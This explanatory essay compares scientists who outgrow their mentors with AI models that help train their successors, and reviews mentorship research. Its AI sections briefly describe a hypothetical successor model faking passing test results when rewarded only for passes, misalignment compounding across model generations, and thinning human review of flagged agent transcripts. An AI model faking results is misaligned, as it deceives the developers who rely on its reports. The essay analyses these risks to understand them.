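# What mentors pass on to successors who surpass them, in science and in AI training

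## Mentors in science and models that help train their successors

Scientists learn to do research by working for years under an older scientist, and some go on to do better work than their mentor. In a roughly similar way, companies now use their current language models (programs that learn from vast amounts of text to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks) to help build more capable successors. In both settings, people hope to pass on more than skill. A company may want a model's honesty to carry over to a successor whose work its engineers can no longer fully check, just as a chemist may want her students to keep reporting their failed experiments after she retires.

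### Apprenticeship in science

A mentor in science trains a younger scientist, usually by supervising a doctorate or the temporary research post, called a postdoctoral position, that often follows. The younger scientist is called the student, though studies also use the terms protégé, mentee and advisee. A science doctorate takes three or four years in much of Europe and more often five or six in the United States, and postdoctoral work commonly adds several more. The mentor usually finds the funding, supplies the equipment and reads the drafts.

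Scholars have never agreed on what counts as mentoring. The National Academies' *The Science of Effective Mentorship in STEMM* (2019), a review covering science, technology, engineering, mathematics and medicine, cites a survey that found more than 50 definitions in work published between 1990 and 2007. In the oldest model, apprenticeship, mentors are meant to reproduce their own skills in their apprentices. The review also describes role modelling, in which mentors guide students' behaviour, values and attitudes, often without deliberate teaching. It notes that one mentor rarely meets all of a student's needs. Most students learn from several people, so a student's resemblance to one mentor is, by itself, weak evidence that the mentor passed on the shared trait.

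A new student in a laboratory that studies how bacteria become resistant to antibiotics will almost certainly write a thesis on resistance, and may still be studying resistance twenty years later. Problem choice is recorded in publications, so it is fairly easy to count. Taste, which is judgement about which problems are worth working on and what counts as a good answer, is harder to measure. The student sees it when the mentor abandons a feasible experiment because even a clear result would settle nothing.

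The student also picks up methods, such as how to grow cultures and which statistical test to run. Part of any method is tacit knowledge, which people use but have not written down, and often cannot. An experienced researcher may see at a glance that a culture has gone wrong but be unable to explain how they can tell. Finally, the student picks up norms, or shared rules of conduct. If everyone in the laboratory sends data to any outsider who asks and lists failed runs in the appendix of each paper, the newcomer will probably do the same.

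A norm belongs to a group, and people may follow it only because others are watching. A value is an individual's lasting disposition to treat some outcomes or kinds of conduct as better than others, and it shows in choices as well as in words. A student who shares data because a journal demands it is following a norm. If she also shares data when no journal demands it and sharing would help a rival, that is better evidence that she holds the value.

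### What it means for a student to surpass a mentor

In 1813, Humphry Davy, one of the most celebrated chemists of his day, took on Michael Faraday, a young bookbinder, as an assistant at the Royal Institution in London. In 1831, two years after Davy's death, Faraday demonstrated electromagnetic induction, the principle behind the electric generator. Many people now rank Faraday above Davy, but nobody could have done so while Davy was training him.

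That delay is typical, because people judge a scientist's strength by prizes, citations and the number of successful students the scientist has trained, all of which take decades to accumulate. These measures are also imperfect. Citations grow with the size of a field, and a famous mentor's name can help a student win the prize that later counts as proof that the student surpassed the mentor.

The mentor is nearly always the stronger scientist while the training lasts. The National Academies describe four stages in a mentoring relationship, drawn from research in the 1980s: initiation, cultivation, separation, and redefinition. During separation the student seeks independence, and during redefinition the two either part or become something like peers. Students who overtake their mentors mostly do so in these last two stages.

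In AI training, a successor is the next model in a series. It is normally more capable than the one before, and may already surpass it while the older model is still grading its work. Researchers call it weak-to-strong generalization when a stronger model trained on a weaker model's labels outperforms the weaker model. AI generations are also far shorter than scientific ones, and the gaps in ability between them are wide. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares models by the length of the software tasks they can complete about half the time. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 managed tasks that take people about four minutes, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks that take 12 hours. The history of science is therefore most directly relevant to what a student keeps after leaving a stronger mentor, and only indirectly to what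 a weaker supervisor can instil in a stronger learner.

### How companies make a language model

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns text into a prediction of what comes next. In pretraining, a computer processes an enormous quantity of text with the model, piece by piece, and adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. If the model gave that piece a probability *p*, its loss for the piece is −log *p*, and training lowers the average loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes loss as a measure of how well the raw model compresses the information in text, and notes that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A low loss is not evidence that a model is honest, because the text includes writing by both liars and truthful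 people, and the model has to predict both.

Later steps shape how the model behaves. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, something scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. According to Kaplan, this stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistants. The same procedure thus instils both skills and values, using different scores for each. Distillation trains one model to imitate another's outputs. Engineers often use it to give a smaller, cheaper model much of a large model's ability.

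The base model is the model before whichever training step is being studied. It matters because a trait the base model already had did not come from that step, no matter how closely the finished model resembles its teacher.

### How one model shapes the next

A supervisor model is an AI model whose labels, grades or data developers use to train another model, its successor. It influences the successor most directly through the text it writes. For example, it may write thousands of worked solutions to mathematics problems, and the developers discard the wrong ones and train the successor on the rest.

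A supervisor model can also influence its successor more subtly, by grading answers. Developers write principles, for example that an answer should admit uncertainty where there is some. The supervisor model then picks the answer in each pair that better fits the principles, and its choices are used as the score in reinforcement learning. The successor therefore learns the principles as the supervisor model interprets them. Anthropic introduced a method of this kind, called constitutional AI, in 2022.

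Models also write the software that trains other models. Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. An automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they are merged. A bug in a scoring program can reward the wrong behavior throughout a training run, even though code doesn't carry values the way a graded answer does.

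In research, the models' record on methods differs from their record on taste. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster while passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

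Models are further behind in research taste. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which one of its researchers had gone down an unproductive path, showed models only the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude model, given the outcome of each session, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the human one 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher's move was already strong, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

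In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026), working for Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI, gave models a harder test. The models had to discover a training technique as good as one in a recent human-written paper they had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains.

In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing figures on how much of its AI research and development its models do. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported that Claude led about 26% of that work in August.

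The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains how Anthropic arrived at the 26% figure. Anthropic sampled internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and identified about 15,000 model-development tasks. It sorted these into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude investigated how people and models carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 to AL5. At AL5, the AI works with no human involvement. At AL4, which is roughly what "led" means, the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. Claude had not reached AL5 in any of the work, but it collaborated or did more in over 90% of it.

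The estimate is useful but somewhat circular, since Claude models both gathered the evidence and judged it. IT之家 puts the starting point at less than 1% in February, while a Reuters story carried by KSL, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026), puts it at 1% in March. Either way, the rise took about half a year.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending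 on the analysis, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The science-communication group Globaia adds in its summary that AI mainly helps the researchers and cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

People still direct the work but see little of it firsthand. KSL reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any time in August. According to IT之家, a monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review and passes about 50 of them to human reviewers.

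### Why a skill can pass on without a value

A person's or model's values affect how they choose to use their capabilities. Suppose a supervisor model attempts ten programming problems, solves seven and admits that it failed on the other three. The developers sensibly remove errors by keeping only the solutions that pass their tests. The successor learns to program from those seven solutions but never sees the supervisor admit failure, because the filter removed all three admissions. If the developers then reward the successor solely for passing tests, it has a reason to fake a pass when it gets stuck, and nothing in its training data discourages this.

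The same thing can happen in a laboratory, where a student may master the mentor's statistics and then quietly drop the runs that spoil the result. The world corrects a lack of skill more reliably than a lack of values. Code that doesn't work fails no matter who wrote it, and learning from such failures can make a student much better than the teacher. But a student who lacks a value such as honesty may have no trouble until being honest has a downside, and by then the training is over.

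Anthropic raises the concern that the rare misalignment in its models today, meaning conduct their developers did not intend, could compound as models build their successors, "growing more frequent but less understood". The company presents this as one of several possible futures. In another, well-aligned models find better solutions than people have.

It helps to judge between such futures by separating the ways a trait can persist or change along a lineage. A trait is anything measurable that could pass from one generation to the next, and a lineage is a chain in which each member trains the next or supplies its training data. Transmission occurs when a student acquires a trait because the mentor trained them. Selection changes how common a trait is because people who have it are more or less likely than others to win posts, stay in the field or train many students. A company also selects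 when it trains several candidate models and releases the one with the best scores. Drift is change over generations that nobody intended, caused by copying errors, selection or the learner's own tendencies. For example, if a supervisor model slightly favours long answers, its successor may write longer ones and favour them more strongly when it grades the next model.

To find out which values survive many such steps, an observer would have to measure each value in the choices of both teacher and learner, preferably in situations where acting on it means giving something up. Even a close match would not prove that the mentor passed the value on, because honest students may seek out honest mentors and would then resemble them even if the mentors had taught them nothing.

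## How to tell what was taught from who was selected

Students of successful scientists tend to succeed themselves. Sun, Caccioli and colleagues (2024), in *The academic Great Gatsby Curve*, measured this tendency in 245,506 mentor–student pairs across 22 disciplines, where the training ended between 2000 and 2013. They ranked mentors by citations to their papers from the five years before the training ended, and students by citations to their papers from the five years after. The correlation between the two rankings rose over the period. Students whose mentors ranked near the top or bottom were especially likely to rank similarly.

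The title comes from economics, where the Great Gatsby curve shows that children's incomes follow their parents' more closely in societies with more income inequality. Sun and colleagues found the same relation in science. Students' standing follows their mentors' closely in philosophy, where a few authors receive most of the citations, but only loosely in microbiology, where citations are spread more evenly.

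Mentors and students choose each other, unlike parents and children. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that more successful mentors can be pickier, and that this could produce a correlation even if mentors had no effect on their students.

### Sorting of students to mentors

Suppose a department has two mentors and ten new students, and neither mentor teaches anything. The famous mentor picks first and takes the five strongest students. Ten years later those five have the better careers, and the department concludes that the famous mentor is a fine teacher. The strongest new applicants then apply to the same mentor. Because of this sorting, the success of a mentor's past students can be an excellent predictor of how well future ones will do, even if the mentor teaches them nothing.

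Economics has unusually good data on the problem. In *Dissertation Paths*, Angrist and Diederichs (2025) followed roughly 8,000 people who earned doctorates in economics and related subjects at eight elite American universities, and counted each graduate's articles in leading journals over the next six years. Of the predictors they averaged, the success of a mentor's earlier students was the best. When those earlier students had published one more article each, the new student published 0.43 more, an increase of about 25%. Students with at least one mentor in the top tenth for research output published 0.70 more articles than other students.

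Angrist and Diederichs then compared universities instead of students. If mentors merely divide up a fixed pool of talent, who works with whom inside Princeton makes no difference to Princeton's average. So they asked whether a university's graduates published more, on average, in periods when it employed more of these outstanding mentors. The evidence for an effect was much weaker in this comparison, and strongest for mentors' own research output. They conclude that successful mentors attract students who are likely to succeed, but don't necessarily improve those students' chances. With only eight universities to compare, however, they could easily have missed a modest effect of teaching.

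In *Fast Track or Failure*, van Ours and Ridder studied economics students at three Dutch universities. Those with research-active mentors finished more often and dropped out less. This seemed to be because such mentors attract and select better students, and the study found no evidence that having a research-active mentor helped in itself.

Assigning students to mentors by lottery would separate what was taught from who was selected, but universities rarely do this. AI developers can copy a base model exactly and train each copy with a different supervisor model, so no copy starts out more talented. Without a lottery, researchers who study scientists can compare students with similar records, compare real academic family trees with randomized ones, or study events that removed mentors for reasons unrelated to their students.

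### Students who disappear from the record

Dropouts cause a different distortion. If a mentor takes on ten students, and eight leave research while two become stars, a list of working scientists includes only the two stars. A colleague who takes on two students and helps both build solid careers looks worse on that list.

Xing, Fan and colleagues (2022) aimed to bring students who left academia back into the analysis in *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups*. They combined an online academic family tree with publication records for 309,654 scientists in chemistry, physics and neuroscience. A student's group size was the number of students, including that student, whom the mentor trained within five years before or after the student's graduation. For each graduation year, the top quarter counted as big groups and the bottom quarter as small ones. A student counted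 as surviving in academia if they trained at least one student of their own within 25 years.

In the 1990s, students from big groups were 30% to 40% less likely to stay in academia than students from small groups. The gap was wider in physics in 1990, when 61% of small-group students stayed and 33% of big-group students did, according to Physics World's *Early-career researchers in large research groups are more likely to leave academia*. Among those who stayed, students from big groups drew more citations per year and trained more students. Among everyone who started, small-group students drew more citations in all three fields and trained more students in physics and neuroscience. Leaving out the dropouts therefore reverses which kind of group appears to produce more successful scientists.

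*Academic mentees thrive in big groups, but survive in small groups* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2025), the journal version, reports the same pattern at institutions of differing prestige. Slashdot's *Study Reveals Lab Size Impacts PhD Students' Academic Careers* puts the published survival gap at 38% to 48% between the 1980s and 1995.

To check whether group size itself mattered, the 2022 analysis matched students from big groups with similar students from small ones. The researchers divided each characteristic, such as the mentor's number of publications, into broad bands, paired students who fell into the same band on every characteristic, and discarded anyone without a partner. In the matched data, coming from a big group was the most significant predictor of leaving. Having a mentor who published a great deal also lowered the odds of staying. In a study of nearly 40,000 scientists, reported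 by Chemistry World, Uzzi's group at Northwestern University likewise compared students of mentors with similar records.

Xing and colleagues think the most likely cause is that busy mentors have little time for each student. In big groups, students who stayed had written more papers with their mentor than those who left, but small groups showed no noticeable difference. In a University of Copenhagen (2025) announcement, Roberta Sinatra, one of the researchers, also pointed to fierce competition for the mentor's time.

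That explanation is plausible but unproven, because matching can only balance traits that are in the records, and ambition isn't recorded. If big groups admit more students who always meant to go into industry, they will lose more students however attentive the mentor is. The analysis also controls for students' publications in the first five years of their careers. A good mentor helps produce those papers, so controlling for them may hide some of the benefit of good training.

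The family tree also has gaps. Volunteers fill it in, and a scientist whose students nobody has entered counts as a dropout. Ke, Liang and colleagues (2022) warn in *A dataset of mentorship in bioscience with semantic and demographic estimations* that the people in the tree may not be representative.

The economics data give less support to the idea that students suffer when a mentor divides attention among many of them. Angrist and Diederichs found no sign that students of mentors with many advisees did worse, even though their averages include dropouts and other graduates who published nothing. Writing papers with a mentor had no effect either. Perhaps a mentor's time matters more in a laboratory, where students need help with equipment and experiments, than in economics. The studies also use different measures of success, and a graduate can publish several articles without ever training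 a student.

Sun and colleagues found that students left academia significantly more often when their mentors received no citations during the years studied.

### Randomized family trees and the case for weaker mentors

If mentors pass on the ability to train others, mentors with many students should produce students who also train many. Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010) tested this in *The role of mentorship on protégé performance* using the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a database of who supervised whom that covered 114,666 mathematicians and went back to 1637. They focused on 7,259 who graduated between 1900 and 1960 because the records of those mathematicians' students were the most reliable.

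They measured fecundity, the number of students a mathematician trains over a career, which is a rough indicator of standing. Members of the US National Academy of Sciences had trained far more students than other mathematicians, and people who published more also trained more. The data fitted well with two overlapping groups, the "haves", who trained 9.8 students each on average, and the "have-nots", who trained 0.47. Those averages stayed stable over the 60 years, even as wars and research funding changed the share of mathematicians in each group.

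Malmgren and colleagues shuffled the family tree to find out what chance alone would produce. A computer repeatedly picked two students who had graduated in the same year and swapped their mentors. This changed who trained whom, but each mentor kept the same number of students, graduating in the same years, and each student still trained as many people as in real life. The researchers built 1,000 such trees, and another 1,000 in which they swapped students only between mentors who had graduated in the same year as each other, which preserved the age gap between mentor and student.

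A shuffled tree contains no systematic link between a mentor's fecundity and a student's. If students of a certain kind of mentor trained an average of five people each in the real tree but four in the shuffled trees, those students' fecundity would be 25% higher than expected.

Students whose mentors trained fewer than three students in total went on to train 37% more students than expected, regardless of when in the mentor's career they were trained. Among students whose mentors trained ten or more, those from the first third of the mentor's career trained 29% more than expected, while those from the last third trained 31% fewer.

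The 37% result is the closest this research comes to showing that weaker mentors produce stronger successors. But students of a mentor with very low fecundity will, on average, do better than the mentor even if students and mentors are paired at random. If a quarter of mathematicians were haves, for example, the average fecundity would be 0.25 × 9.8 + 0.75 × 0.47, or about 2.8. A mentor with one or two students would be below that average, so a randomly assigned student would be expected to train more people than the mentor did. The 37% is the excess over this chance level, not a measure of how far students surpassed their mentors.

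An excellent mathematician and devoted teacher may have trained few students, perhaps because they died young or worked somewhere with hardly any doctoral students.

Malmgren and colleagues suggest that mentors with few students may be more aware of the time and resources that good mentoring takes, and so give each student richer training. Alternatively, these mentors may select or attract students with more aptitude for mentoring. Their method cannot distinguish between these explanations. When the computer swaps two students, it separates each student from the mentor they chose and were taught by, so either choice or teaching could account for a difference between the real tree and the shuffled ones.

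Prolific mentors' early students went on to train unusually many students of their own, while their later students trained unusually few. This rules out a simple account in which each mentor has a fixed style that students copy, but it leaves open the same question of whether the mentoring or the students changed. The mentors may have given less to each student as their careers went on, or more ambitious students may have preferred mentors who were still rising.

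The group-size findings make the attention explanation somewhat more likely for physics and neuroscience, where students from small groups also trained more people on average. But students also choose to join small groups, so selection could explain the result too. A mentor with few students can have successors who train unusually many people, but nobody has shown that the mentor's training is the reason.

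### When mentors leave for reasons unrelated to their students

On 7 April 1933, the Nazi government passed a law that expelled Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the German civil service, to which most professors belonged. By the end of 1934, it had removed 41 of the country's 224 mathematics professors from their posts. Göttingen lost 10 of 17 and Berlin 5 of 13, while many departments lost nobody. Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, used these dismissals to measure how much a department's quality affects its doctoral students.

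He assembled records of 690 people who received a mathematics doctorate from a German university between 1923 and 1938, and followed their careers for decades. He scored each professor by the citations to their papers in top journals from 1925 to 1932, divided by the eight years. A department's quality in a given year was the average score of its professors. The dismissed professors made up 18% of all professors but 47% of the citation-weighted publications, so the quality of leading departments such as Göttingen and Berlin fell sharply. But the average score rose in ten of the 18 departments that lost professors, because the people they lost had below-average scores.

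Waldinger compared how students' outcomes changed in departments affected by the dismissals with how they changed elsewhere over the same years. This removes the effect of permanent differences between departments, such as Göttingen's appeal to the best students, and of national changes that affected every department alike. He used only the changes in faculty quality that came from the dismissals, because a department might also improve for reasons that attracted better students. His estimates are for a rise in faculty quality of one standard deviation, a common measure of how widely departments differ.

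| Outcome | Average for all students | Effect of one standard deviation better faculty |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Had any lifetime citations | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

Sorting explains these large effects much less convincingly than it would explain a plain correlation. The comparison assumes that affected and unaffected departments would have followed similar paths without the dismissals, and Waldinger reports several checks that support this. Leaving out Jewish students, whom the regime was also persecuting, did not change the results. The design would still overstate the effect of teaching if able students had avoided the depleted departments after 1933. This is a reasonable worry because the average doctoral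 student had changed university about once.

It is less certain what the students lost, because Waldinger measured the quality of the whole department, not of each student's mentor. When Richard Courant left Göttingen, students lost his contacts and recommendation letters as well as his teaching. Waldinger's companion study, *Peer Effects in Science*, found that the quality of the local department did not affect the output of established professors. It suggests that local colleagues matter more to young researchers because young researchers do not yet have a professional network elsewhere. Losing a collaborator can also do harm. *Superstar Extinction* found that after a leading scientist died, collaborators' quality-adjusted publication rates fell by a lasting 5% to 8%.

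Kikuchi and Nakajima (2017), in *Evaluating Professor Value-added*, came closer to isolating the individual mentor's effect. They studied a leading Japanese physics programme where applicants name the mentors they want and get in only if one of them agrees, so students are not matched to mentors at random. But when a mentor retires, moves or dies, the students usually stay and finish under somebody else.

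Kikuchi and Nakajima measured how much each student's research output grew between the master's and doctoral stages, which cancels out any fixed difference in talent. They reasoned that if mentors differ in quality, replacing one should make average growth vary more between successive cohorts in the same laboratory, because some cohorts would benefit from the change and others would suffer. Growth did vary more, and they used the extra variation to make a minimum estimate of how much mentors matter. Having a mentor one standard deviation better raised a doctoral student's growth in research output by 0.54 standard deviations and added 0.64 first-author papers in top journals.

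Students might see a retirement coming and avoid that mentor, so the researchers repeated the analysis with only relocations and deaths. The effect remained strong. It also remained substantial when they didn't count papers that students had written with their mentors, which makes it unlikely that the students had merely lost a productive co-author.

The German and Japanese studies are good evidence that training improves research careers. In both, better faculty or mentors led to better results, which is evidence against any general rule that weaker mentors produce stronger students. The findings fit reasonably well with the American economics data, in which the evidence of a causal effect was strongest for mentors' own research output. However, all of these studies measure publications, citations and posts, not honesty or any other value.

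### Separating selection from transmission with the Price equation

A value can become rarer in the next generation even if every mentor who holds it passes it on, because those who hold it most strongly may train the fewest students. The Price equation, which George Price worked out for genetics, splits the change in a trait's average into a part due to selection and a part due to differences between students and their mentors.

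Let *z* be a mentor's rigour on a scale from 0 to 1 and *w* the number of students the mentor trains. Let Δ*z* be the average rigour of those students minus the mentor's own. A mentor with *w* students adds *w* people with average rigour *z* + Δ*z* to the next generation. The students' average rigour is therefore the sum of *w*(*z* + Δ*z*) over all mentors, divided by the sum of *w*. Dividing both sums by the number of mentors turns them into averages, with E( ) meaning the average over mentors:

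students' mean = E(*wz*)/mean(*w*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)/mean(*w*)

To get the change between generations, subtract the mentors' mean, mean(*z*), which can also be written as mean(*w*) × mean(*z*)/mean(*w*):

change in mean = [E(*wz*) − mean(*w*) × mean(*z*)]/mean(*w*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)/mean(*w*)

The expression in square brackets is the definition of the covariance of *w* and *z*, which is positive when rigorous mentors train more students than others and negative when they train fewer. That gives the Price equation:

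change in mean = Cov(*w*, *z*)/mean(*w*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)/mean(*w*)

The covariance term is the contribution of selection. The other term, usually called transmission, weights each mentor's Δ*z* by the number of students who share it.

Take three mentors, and suppose that each student ends up 0.05 more rigorous than their mentor.

| Mentor's rigour (*z*) | Students trained (*w*) | Each student's rigour |
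|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.65 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.35 |

The mentors' average rigour is 0.60, and they train an average of two students each. The average of *wz* is (0.9 + 1.2 + 0.9)/3 = 1.0, so the covariance is 1.0 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2. Dividing by 2 gives a selection term of −0.10. The transmission term is 2 × 0.05/2 = +0.05. Average rigour should therefore fall by 0.05, to 0.55. Averaging the six students directly gives the same result, (0.95 + 2 × 0.65 + 3 × 0.35)/6 = 0.55.

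Every student is more rigorous than their mentor, yet the field as a whole has become less rigorous. Someone who compared only each student with their mentor would report steady progress. To keep the average at 0.60, each student would have to improve on their mentor by 0.10. If the most rigorous mentor had trained three students and the least rigorous had trained one, the same improvement of 0.05 per student would have raised the average to 0.75.

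Rigorous mentors might have fewer students because careful work is slow, or because employers reward publishable results. The equation holds whatever the reason, because it is an accounting identity. It can't predict the next generation unless there is reason to expect *w* and Δ*z* to stay the same. It also needs adjusting when students have several mentors, for instance by counting a fraction of each student toward each mentor.

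Its transmission term doesn't measure teaching either, because it depends only on how students compare with their mentors at the end. Suppose the three students of the least rigorous mentor arrived and left with a rigour of 0.35. The mentor taught them no rigour, but the equation still gives a gain of 0.05 for each. Similarly, if a student with a rigour of 0.9 joins a mentor who also has 0.9 and leaves unchanged, Δ*z* is zero. This looks like perfect transmission, but the student matches the mentor entirely because of sorting.

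The remedy is to measure the student on arrival as well. Δ*z* then splits into the initial gap between the student and the mentor, which reflects sorting, and the student's change during training. Some of that change would have happened under any mentor, so a comparison group is still needed. Hardly anyone has measured a scientist's rigour or honesty before the doctorate, but AI developers can test the base model before the supervisor model influences it.

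## Passing on problem choice and scientific taste

The dismissals in Germany and the retirements in Japan are good evidence that training improves research careers, but a count of papers doesn't show what the students learned. For *Scientific Elite* (1977), the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman traced the careers of every American who won a Nobel science prize up to 1972, and asked 41 of the 56 laureates then living in the United States what they had learned as students. Of the 92 who had done their prizewinning research in the country, 48 had worked under an older laureate as students, postdoctoral researchers or junior collaborators.

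The laureates talked about their mentors' high standards, and about learning to recognise an important problem and an elegant solution. They gave little weight to the facts they had picked up in those years, and some remarked that others in the laboratory knew more than the mentor did.

This testimony comes from prizewinners speaking decades later. The same mentors trained many people who won nothing, and those people might remember the same lessons. Zuckerman also found that future laureates and eminent mentors had sought each other out. Bukodi, Goldthorpe and Steinberg, in *Social stratification in science*, call this "bilateral associative selection" and ask how far it was specific to the United States. A young scientist who can tell which senior researchers are doing important work has some taste before the training begins.

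Family trees of Nobel laureates look even more impressive than the interviews, but they are weak evidence that anything in particular passed from mentor to student. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Yes, scientific progress depends on like a thousand people* cites an analysis in *Nature* that placed 702 of 736 laureates (95%) in a single academic lineage. Academic family trees merge as they grow, because a student with two mentors joins their trees together. *A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) shows that one connected tree has also held the large majority of people in the Mathematics Genealogy Project since the nineteenth century, though most of them never trained a student.

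Nobel prizes also depend on who nominates whom. In economics, past laureates can nominate candidates. LSE's *Nobel dynasties* (2024) compares the economists who won with others who plausibly could have. Having taught a laureate helped most, and in a remarkable number of cases the student won first. Having studied alongside a future laureate also helped. Among candidates who deserved the prize, having a laureate as a mentor lowered the chance of winning, though it presumably made it easier to become a candidate.

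That last result means that a prize can reflect a mentor's or a student's support as well as the winner's judgement about problems. It doesn't mean that laureates train people badly. If a famous mentor's support gets slightly weaker economists onto the list, the mentor's students on that list will win less often than the rest, however good their training was.

### Four generations of pharmacologists

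Robert Kanigel's book *Apprentice to Genius* (1986) shows what changed along one line of mentors and students. Bernard Brodie trained Julius Axelrod, Axelrod trained Solomon Snyder, and Snyder trained Candace Pert. All four studied how drugs and the body's own chemicals work, increasingly in the nervous system.

Brodie liked to enter a field without reading up on it. In the excerpts in Marginal Revolution's *Apprentice to Genius* (2021), colleagues recall that he preferred questioning people to studying journals, and that his questions could sound childish. One admirer said he would end up asking "just the questions you should have asked ten years ago."

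Axelrod met him in 1946, while working in a laboratory that tested vitamin supplements. He needed advice on why two common painkillers sometimes left the blood unable to carry oxygen properly. Snyder (2005) recounts in *Julius Axelrod*, a memoir of his mentor, that the two men spent several hours at their first meeting discussing how to attack the problem. The chemical structure of one of the drugs, acetanilide, suggested that the body might turn it into aniline, which was known to cause the condition. Axelrod devised a simple test for aniline in blood and urine, and the more aniline he found, the worse the condition was. Within weeks he had also identified the drug's main breakdown product, which relieved pain without the harm and is now sold as Tylenol.

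Axelrod kept this approach for the rest of his career. He disliked complicated experiments and elaborate theoretical schemes, and it irritated him when scientists spent months in the library developing a project. His advice was to follow your nose. He also distrusted any difference too small to establish without a statistical test. This standard for a good answer suited his field, where the right experiment often gave a large effect, but it would be poor advice for someone studying the small risks of a widely used drug.

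Axelrod's 1970 Nobel prize came from work that began as a side interest. Seymour Kety, the scientific director of the National Institute of Mental Health, had obtained radioactive epinephrine and norepinephrine, two chemicals that carry signals in the body, to test a theory about schizophrenia. He gave some to Axelrod to use as he wished. Axelrod and his colleagues injected the chemicals into animals and found that they collected and stayed in organs rich in sympathetic nerves, such as the heart. The team then destroyed those nerves on one side of a cat's head, and norepinephrine no longer built up in the salivary gland and eye muscles on that side. The nerves were switching the signal off by taking the chemical back up, whereas most researchers had assumed that enzymes did so by breaking it down.

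Snyder also recalls that Axelrod often found something promising in results Snyder thought were too dull to show anyone. The two then sat down with the data while Axelrod wrote the paper by hand, working in Snyder's contributions. In these sessions, a student could see which results Axelrod pursued and which he dropped. In his autobiographical article *A Life of Neurotransmitters* (2017), Snyder calls his two years with Axelrod transformative and says they were his entire research training.

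Yet Snyder worked differently from Axelrod, who was usually running an experiment by 8:30 in the morning, even when he was famous. Snyder called himself a "klutz" who would break anything he touched, according to the National Science and Technology Medals Foundation's *Solomon H. Snyder*. He credited his success to reading widely, including in areas of science unrelated to the brain, a way of getting ideas that Brodie would have found strange.

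Snyder did keep the preference for simple experiments. He developed a way of finding receptors, the molecules on cells to which drugs and chemical signals attach. The Lasker Foundation's *Solomon Snyder* reports that other scientists mocked it as "bind-and-grind", and that he replied that he didn't mind being unsophisticated. But he had adapted the method from Pedro Cuatrecasas, who was not one of his mentors, so some of what he passed on came from outside the lineage.

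Snyder and Pert used it to find the opiate receptor in 1973. Dynamic Planet's *Notes to 'Apprentice to Genius' by Robert Kanigel (1985)* (2003), posted online, attributes to them a rule about choosing problems with great care and separating the important from the merely interesting. According to the notes, Snyder still asked himself "What would Julie do?" years after leaving Axelrod. The notes are anonymous and second-hand, but the question is a good example of what inherited taste might look like, because Snyder was applying his mentor's judgement to problems his mentor had never worked on.

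The subject changed at each step, from painkillers to the chemistry of nerve signals to receptors. Personal habits differed too. Benfey, in *Science's Mentoring Process*, found it comforting that Kanigel's scientists included both workaholics and people who kept regular hours, and that some were clumsy at the bench. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg (1987), reviewing *Apprentice to Genius*, thought the constant was an aggressive readiness to experiment at every opportunity, without waiting for theory to become clear or fearing that they would sometimes be wrong.

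That constancy may have causes other than a shared mentor. For several decades this field offered many important questions that a simple chemical test could answer, so anyone who preferred quick, simple experiments had a good chance of success, whoever had trained them. Kanigel also chose the lineage because it was successful. Lederberg points out that nobody has sampled the failures, and adds that successful mentors get better at choosing students with experience. Brodie, a high-school dropout, came from no such lineage. Martin Zatz, a veteran of Axelrod's laboratory, was talking about access as much as training when he told Kanigel that the drawback of the mentor chain was "that you don't get anywhere unless you're in one".

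### Students of future prizewinners

To get beyond single lineages, researchers need many mentors who have similar records but differ in the skill that might pass on. Uzzi's group at Northwestern looked for such mentors in a study of 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, who published 1,167,518 papers between 1960 and 2017 (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020, *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*).

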